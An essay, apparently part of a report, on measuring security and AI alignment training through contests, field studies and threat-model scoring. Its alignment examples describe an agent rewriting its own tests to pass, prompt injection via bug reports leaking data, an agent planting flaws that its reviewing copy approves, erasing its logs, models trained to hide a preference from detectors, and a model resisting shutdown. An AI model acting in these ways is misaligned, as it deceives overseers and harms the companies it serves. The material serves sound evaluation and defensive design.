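Contests require people to find a weakness themselves. In a capture-the-flag contest, players break into a system or solve a puzzle to obtain a secret piece of text called the flag. *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges* (2024) distinguishes "jeopardy" contests, in which players solve separate problems, from "attack-defense" contests, in which teams attack one another's systems while protecting their own.

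Scoring is simple, since a player either has the flag or doesn't. The skill a flag demonstrates depends on the problem. *Cybench* (2024), which used 40 problems from four contests to test AI models, notes that some resemble toy puzzles while others closely simulate professional hacking. It calls the contests well-established tools for teaching and measuring security skills, and cites research by Švábenský and colleagues. But a flag doesn't show whether the player reasoned well, guessed, or copied a teammate. Teachers can learn more from a record of what each player tried, and *Applications of Educational Data Mining and Learning Analytics on Data From Cybersecurity Training* (2023) covers the analysis of such records.

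The US National Security Agency, Google and Facebook have all run contests to find recruits, according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022). These employers evidently find the results useful for recruiting, but that doesn't show that the scores predict performance at work. As with other unsupervised tests, a high score may also reflect an AI model's ability rather than the player's.

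### Build It, Break It, Fix It

Most security contests reward people only for breaking systems. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016) describes a contest that also rewards them for building secure ones. First, small teams each write a program to the same specification, which includes security goals. Next, teams look for defects in one another's programs and prove each one with a test case, which the organizers check against a reference program. Security flaws count for more than ordinary bugs. Finally, the builders fix their programs.

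The scoring discourages teams from padding their totals with duplicate reports. Suppose two attacking teams submit five test cases against a program, and the builders show that a single repair fixes all five. The builders then regain some of the points they lost, and the attackers lose points for reporting the same defect more than once. Each team gets separate scores for building and breaking, which show whether it is good at only one of them.

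The score for building a program still depends on who attacks it. A program may survive because it is secure or because no strong team examined it, which also makes scores from different years hard to compare. Organizers could reduce this problem by having the same experienced team attack every program.

An alignment program could borrow the format for evaluations. One group of participants would write a test to detect whether a model has a hidden preference, such as the one for owls in the Anthropic fellows' experiment. A second group would train models that have the preference but pass the test. The organizers would confirm that each of these models still shows the preference in ordinary use, and mix in some models without it. The first group would lose points for every model with the preference that its test missed and for every false alarm.

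Because the attackers would have planted the preference themselves, everyone would know the right answer within days. This would give participants the clearer feedback on their evaluations that ARENA's participants wanted. But it wouldn't show that the tests would detect a preference nobody had planted, or one in a model more capable than any of the participants' models.

### An example question for alignment

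A concept inventory for alignment might include this question.

In a hypothetical scenario, a company trains an AI agent to repair software. The agent earns a reward whenever all the automated tests pass, and it can edit any file in the project, including the tests. By the end of training, the tests pass on 98 percent of tasks, but that falls to 60 percent when engineers restore the original tests.

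*Question.* Choose the change to the training that would most reliably close this gap.

| Answer | Misconception |
|---|---|
| A. Base the reward on a copy of the tests that the agent can't edit | None (best answer) |
| B. Train for longer with the same reward | More training brings a model closer to what its developers want, whatever the reward measures |
| C. Double the reward for passing all the tests | A larger reward makes a model care more about the intended goal |
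| D. Start from a more capable model | A model that understands what people want will do it |
| E. Tell the agent that its goal is to repair the software | Instructions override what training rewards |

If the last sentence of the scenario said only that users kept finding bugs, the original tests might simply have been incomplete, and none of the answers would clearly be best. Sherman and colleagues often had to add details for this reason. The words "most reliably" also matter, because telling the agent its goal might help somewhat.

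The misconceptions in the table are guesses. A developer should first ask about 30 newcomers the question without the answer options, and replace any wrong option that none of them gives. After a trial, the developer should check whether participants who do well on the rest of the test choose A more often. If they prefer E, the question probably has a flaw like the one about the nuclear treaty, or the experts are wrong.

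A 25-question test would cost about $544,000 at the security project's cost per question. That is less than 1 percent of the funding for talent programs that Thomas-Walters counted, and every program could use the same test.

### Whether alignment experts agree enough

A concept inventory needs questions with right answers. Alignment researchers can agree on why the repair agent's tests passed, even though they disagree about many other things, including, as TASTE found, which research proposals are best.

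Security experts also agreed less than the finished tests suggest. Each Delphi process began with more than 30 experts, but only about 20 took part throughout. Experts who reviewed the questions disputed a few answers, usually because they had assumed something the scenario didn't state. Most changed their minds after hearing the team's explanation, though some may have deferred to the people who wrote the test without being persuaded.

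Nobody has run a similar process to find out where alignment experts agree. But most researchers would probably give the same answers about how common training methods work, why a model can earn a reward in ways its developers didn't intend, and what makes a comparison between two models fair. They would also agree on some limits of their methods. For instance, detecting a concept inside a model with a linear probe doesn't prove that the model uses the concept.

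There is much less agreement on how likely advanced AI is to escape human control, how soon that might happen, and which research would do most to prevent it. A question on these topics with one right answer would mainly measure whether participants agree with whoever wrote it.

A test can still measure whether participants understand a disputed argument. For example, an examiner could ask which finding would most weaken the claim that a capable model will resist shutdown because being shut down would prevent it from achieving its goals. Participants should choose the same answer whether or not they accept the claim. Questions like this could replace MATS's self-ratings of how well participants understood each organization's research agenda.

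They could also have helped in the dispute over whether half of MATS's participants couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival, but a short written explanation would be a better test than a multiple-choice question, which supplies the argument. Graders could score the explanation for accuracy without asking whether the participant agrees with the argument.

To check for consensus, a developer should have experts from organizations with different views answer each question before they see the intended answer. If 12 out of 12 experts agree, the developer can be 95 percent confident that at least 78 percent of the whole field would agree. If 30 out of 30 agree, that minimum rises to 90 percent.

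Keeping only questions that pass this check would tilt the test toward settled, mostly technical matters. Programs that taught to the test would then spend less time on disputed questions, some of which determine whether a researcher's work is useful.

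## Security training measured at work

Researchers have to follow trainees back to their jobs to find out whether security training helps them protect real systems. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues did this for threat modeling in *The Battle for New York* (2018).

### Threat modeling at New York City Cyber Command

New York City Cyber Command defends the computers of a city government with more than 300,000 employees. Cyber Command had 67 employees in August 2017, and 25 of them completed the study. Eighteen were technical staff, and the rest worked in management, compliance or support. The participants averaged almost 15 years of experience, but none had applied a threat-modeling method before.

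The training took two hours. In the first hour, an instructor taught groups a method called Center of Gravity, which began as military strategy, and had them practice it on the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars* and on an invented online business. In the second, each person applied the method to their own job with an interviewer who asked questions and repeated their answers back but added no ideas.

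To decide what to protect, people using the method state their objective, list the assets that serve it, and pick the one that all the others depend on. They then ask what that asset does, what it needs to do that, and what would make each need fail. Finally, they work out who or what could cause each failure and write a plan to prevent it. For example, an analyst who relies on monitoring software might realize that part of the network has no sensors.

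Stevens and colleagues measured the results three times.

| When | What participants reported | What others checked |
|---|---|---|
| Right after training | 23 of 25 found the method useful, and 17 felt better able to identify threats | Two senior leaders judged 24 of 25 defense plans at least somewhat likely to work, and 16 detailed enough to carry out |
| After 30 days | 20 used the method's ideas in their daily work, and 21 had put at least one of their defenses in place | Participants averaged 78% on a four-question quiz, up from 69% right after training |
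| After 120 days | Not surveyed | Eight new kinds of defense were in use, and logs and reports showed what three of them had done |

The two leaders didn't know whose plan they were reading, and they correctly rejected a fake one that the researchers had included. But they scored the plans together, so we don't know how closely their scores would have matched if they had worked separately.

After 30 days, only 13 of the 25 could pick out a "critical capability" from three options on the quiz, although 20 said in the survey that they were using the method. Some may have exaggerated their use of it. But people can also use a method well without remembering what its parts are called, so the quiz may be the worse measure.

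The logs are the most unusual part of the study. The agency added a second login step for 80 accounts, which over 120 days stopped attempts from abroad to take over five privileged accounts. It installed 1,331 sensors on previously unmonitored computers, and they detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical. It also invited outside researchers to look for weaknesses in one of its web services for 24 hours, and the 17 who took part found three unknown vulnerabilities, which the agency fixed. Other changes, such as requiring a second person to review edits to access rules, left no comparable record of attacks stopped.

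### How much the training caused

The study had no control group. Stevens and colleagues credit the five protected accounts solely to the introduction of threat modeling. Participants did propose the second login step, but it is a standard precaution that the agency might have added within a few months anyway. The city also reorganized its cyber defense halfway through the study, when the new Cyber Command absorbed a division of the technology department. The new command might well have bought sensors even if its staff had not taken the class.

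The method may also have mattered less than the hour each person spent thinking about their own job with an attentive listener. A later study could test this by giving half the staff an hour with the same interviewer but without the method.

The count of 541 attempts depends on the attackers as well as the training. If the attackers had left those computers alone that autumn, the count would have been zero even with the same training. The content of the participants' plans is a better measure of what they contributed. They proposed 147 defenses, and by their own account 33 percent were new and another 31 percent improved on something the agency already had.

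### The San Diego phishing trial

Phishing emails trick people into opening harmful links or giving away passwords. Training against them once had similarly encouraging results. In several workplaces, employees clicked on fewer simulated phishing emails as training went on. But there was no untrained group for comparison, so nobody could tell whether the employees had learned something or the later emails were easier to spot.

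*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) included an untrained control group. UC San Diego Health randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups of just under 4,000 and, in 2023, sent each person one simulated phishing email in each of eight months. People in the control group who clicked the link saw only an error page. Those in the other four groups saw a training page, which was either plain text or an interactive exercise and covered either phishing in general or the email they had just fallen for.

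Training lowered the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. The difference is statistically significant, but the choice of email had a much larger effect. Only 1.8 percent of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, while 30.8 percent clicked on one about vacation policy. If an organization had sent the vacation email first and the password email last, its failure rate would have fallen by 29 percentage points without any training.

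The trial probably understates what the training did for people who saw it. Employees got a training page only after clicking, and about one in ten clicked in a typical month, so many people in the training groups had not yet seen any training when the next email came. But training people only after they click is also a weakness of the program, because 56 percent of all employees clicked at least once in the eight months.

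An earlier field study from ETH Zurich, published in 2022 by Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, had even less favorable results. About 14,000 employees of one organization received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. According to Ho and colleagues, those who got training after clicking later failed more often than those who got none. In a later, smaller study, Lain and others found small benefits from training, but employees who only got an email warning them about the consequences of failing again did just as well. The training may therefore have helped only by serving as a reminder.

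### Completion, satisfaction and behavior

UC San Diego Health also requires an annual online security course. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently employees had taken it and how often they clicked on simulated phishing links. In an average month of the trial, 84 percent of employees were up to date with the course, a figure an organization could easily report as a success.

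More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24 percent of the sessions. People who completed an interactive exercise had 19 percent lower odds of failing later than people who saw one without finishing it. With the plain pages, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5 percent *higher* odds of failing.

Neither figure is clearly an effect of training. More careful people may be more likely to finish an exercise, and only people who have clicked on several phishing emails can complete several sessions. Ho and colleagues suspect that the content made some difference, because selection alone should have produced similar patterns for both kinds of page. Either way, a completion rate is a poor substitute for measuring behavior.

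Satisfaction is no better. Ho and colleagues cite interview studies in which employees viewed phishing simulations favorably and said they had learned from them.

Even without a control group, there is reason to expect more from the New York training than from the phishing pages. A second login step keeps working after a city turns it on, even if everyone forgets the class, whereas phishing training helps only if a busy nurse remembers it at the right moment. Alignment work is more like the New York case because once a researcher has designed a sound evaluation, others can reuse it.

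### Scoring threats against a reference list

A threat model is harder to score than a click because the grader needs a list of the threats that were there to find in order to know what the analyst missed. Researchers have made such lists for STRIDE, Microsoft's threat-modeling method, which is named for six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. The analyst draws a diagram of how data moves through a system and checks each part for the kinds of threat that apply.

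Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2013), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, tried it with 57 master's students over three years. In the first two years, ten teams analyzed a system for publishing digital newspapers. Two experts decided which threats from a published catalog applied to the system, then graded the reports separately. They disagreed on fewer than 4 percent of the 260 threats that the teams had reported. Each team got two scores:

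precision = correct threats reported / all threats reported

recall = correct threats reported / all threats the team should have found

The strongest team reported 53 correct threats and 15 incorrect ones and missed two, for a precision of 78 percent and a recall of 96 percent. The weakest reported eight correct threats and seven incorrect ones and missed 52, for a precision of 53 percent and a recall of 13 percent. Precision averaged 81 percent and recall 36 percent, so the teams were usually right about the threats they reported but, on average, missed almost two thirds of the threats.

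The students didn't seem to realize how much they had missed. They rated the steps of the method as easy or normal in difficulty, and the teams that found it hardest to identify threats tended to identify the most. An evaluator who relied on the students' sense of how well they had done might have ranked the teams in nearly the reverse order.

*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) uses the same two scores to compare two versions of STRIDE. Students analyzed a home-monitoring system either one component at a time or one pair of interacting components at a time. Precision was about 60 percent for both versions, but recall was 62 percent with single components and 49 percent with pairs. A grader who checked only whether the reported threats were correct would have missed the difference in recall.

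Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the comparison with 45 students, nearly all working in pairs. Precision was lower, at 40 and 43 percent, and they didn't score recall, so the earlier difference remains unconfirmed. Part of the low precision came from the marking rules, under which a threat counted as incorrect if the students left out the description or their assumptions. One pair had seven correct threats and 63 incorrect ones. Mbaka and Tuma didn't grade the students on their performance, because students who want a high grade tend to pad their lists.

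These experiments compared methods and didn't test people before and after training. The closest they came to measuring a gain was in the third year of Scandariato's study, when four teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. At first, every team neglected how the system should verify users' identities, even though the assignment asked for it. Afterward, they wrote detailed rules about passwords, secure connections and suspicious logins. Some of that improvement may have come from working on the same system for longer.

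Precision and recall also count a trivial threat the same as a disastrous one. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) took priority into account in a study of seven practitioners in the car industry, who analyzed an app for updating vehicle software. One team listed threats with STRIDE and ranked them afterward. The other team first agreed on which assets mattered most, then looked only for threats to those. The teams found correct threats at a similar rate, but the team that started with the assets found twice as many high-priority ones. With only two teams, the difference could easily reflect who was on them. Tuma and colleagues then added a second company, for 15 participants in all, and again reported equal numbers of threats but twice as many high-priority ones when teams started with the assets.

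### An exercise for alignment trainees

An alignment program could score threat modeling in much the same way. Participants would get a short description of an AI deployment and 90 minutes to work without help from a model. They would list the ways the deployment could cause harm, describing each step by step, propose a defense for each, and rank them by urgency. The description might read as follows.

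*A software company uses an AI agent to fix bugs. The agent reads reports that customers submit, edits the code and its tests, and has access to the internet and to the company's passwords. It keeps a log of its actions in a folder it can edit. A second copy of the same model reviews every change. An engineer also reviews changes to the payment system.*

The next table has a reference list of failure paths for this deployment, with the ranks that two invented participants, Ines and Tom, gave them. The priorities are also invented, but in a real test a group of experts would set them.

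| Failure path | Priority | A defense that would help | Ines's rank | Tom's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer hides instructions in a bug report, and the agent follows them and sends out private data | High | Let the agent contact only approved sites | 2 | 2 |
| The agent plants a security flaw, and its copy approves the change | High | Add a different model and random checks by engineers | 9 | 1 |
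| The agent alters shared code that the payment system uses, and no engineer looks | High | Extend the engineer's review to that code | Missed | 3 |
| The agent deletes evidence from its log | Medium | Store the log where the agent can't edit it | 5 | 4 |
| The agent weakens the tests so that bad code passes | Medium | Make the tests read-only | 1 | Missed |
| The agent installs a harmful package | Medium | Allow only approved packages | 4 | Missed |
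| The agent posts a password online while looking for help | Medium | Keep passwords out of its reach | 7 | Missed |
| The engineer approves payment changes without reading them | Medium | Slip in flawed changes to check | Missed | Missed |

Ines listed 12 paths, and six of them were false alarms. In one, the agent read the staff's private messages, though nothing in the description would let it do so. For another, she wrote only that "the AI becomes misaligned", with no steps that anyone could block. Tom listed five paths, and one was a false alarm.

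| Measure | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: share of the eight paths found | 6/8 = 75% | 4/8 = 50% |
| False alarms: share of reported paths that were wrong | 6/12 = 50% | 1/5 = 20% |
| Ranking: share of the high-priority paths in the participant's top three | 1/3 = 33% | 3/3 = 100% |
| Defenses: share of the paths found that have a workable defense | 3/6 = 50% | 3/4 = 75% |

Ines found more problems than Tom, but a company that worked down her list would protect the tests first, get to the planted flaw ninth, and never look at the shared code. A company that followed Tom's list would fix the three worst problems first. Tom lost a point on defenses because he proposed telling the reviewing copy to be more careful, which doesn't help if the copy has the same reasons to let the flaw through.

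The program should report these scores separately. The usual way to combine precision and recall is

F = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false alarms + missed)

which gives Ines 12/20, or 60 percent, and Tom 8/13, or 62 percent. The combined score makes two very different answers look the same.

One deployment isn't enough to compare two people. If each path is an independent chance to score, the 25-point gap in coverage between Ines and Tom is only about one standard error. The test works better for a group. If 30 participants each analyze one deployment before the program and another after it, and find about half of the eight paths, the standard error of their average gain is about 5 points. A gain of 15 points would then be fairly easy to detect, as long as half the group gets the deployments in the opposite order.

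Outsiders should grade the answers blind, as with the fellows' research proposals. Tuma (2021) reports in *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems* that she both built the reference analysis for the 2018 STRIDE experiment and graded the reports against it. This overlap is a greater concern for a training program, because its staff want to see improvement. Participants should know that false alarms count against them, or they will pad their lists.

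The graders also need a rule for good answers that aren't on the list. Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in the catalog, so they would have marked a real threat missing from the catalog as a mistake. In alignment, that rule would penalize some of the most valuable answers. Instead, three experts who don't know the author could review each unlisted path. If at least two of them think the steps could happen as described, the path joins the list and the graders rescore everyone.

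Four months later, the program should give participants a new deployment and ask what they have done at work. It could ask each participant for one defense or evaluation they have proposed since the program, then ask a colleague whether the team adopted it. Some jobs offer few chances to propose anything, so the program should ask the same questions of applicants who narrowly missed a place and now do similar work. Without this comparison group, the measurement would have the same problem as the New York study.

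### Threats that have not happened yet

In New York, real attackers tested the new defenses within 120 days. If a company adds a defense to stop its model from planting flaws and sees no incident in that time, the defense may have worked, the model may never have tried to plant any, or it may have succeeded without anyone noticing.

Companies can already test some of the paths in the exercise. They can put hidden instructions into a fake bug report, or offer the agent a harmful package on an isolated computer, and see what it does. For the planted flaw, they can tell a model to plant flaws and count how many the reviewer catches. This test is weaker because a model told to attack may behave differently from one that attacks for its own reasons and tries to avoid detection. A defense that fails this test is clearly inadequate, but one that passes may still fail later. A program should therefore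 report coverage separately for failures that someone has demonstrated and failures that experts only expect.

The reference list is less reliable when it covers how future AI systems might fail. The STRIDE catalog reflects long experience with attacks on ordinary software, but a list of expected AI failures comes largely from experts' arguments, and experts can all overlook the same thing. High coverage of that list shows that a participant thinks of the failures today's experts think of. That is useful for a newcomer, but it doesn't show that the participant can foresee what will go wrong.

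Ranking threats is the hardest skill to score, because a threat's priority depends on both its likelihood and the harm it would do, and nobody has frequencies for events that have never happened. A program should therefore score only the comparisons on which independent experts agree. It should also keep the answers, because a threat that graders mark as a false alarm in 2026 may have happened by 2029. Rescoring the old answers would then show which participants and which experts had recognized the threat.
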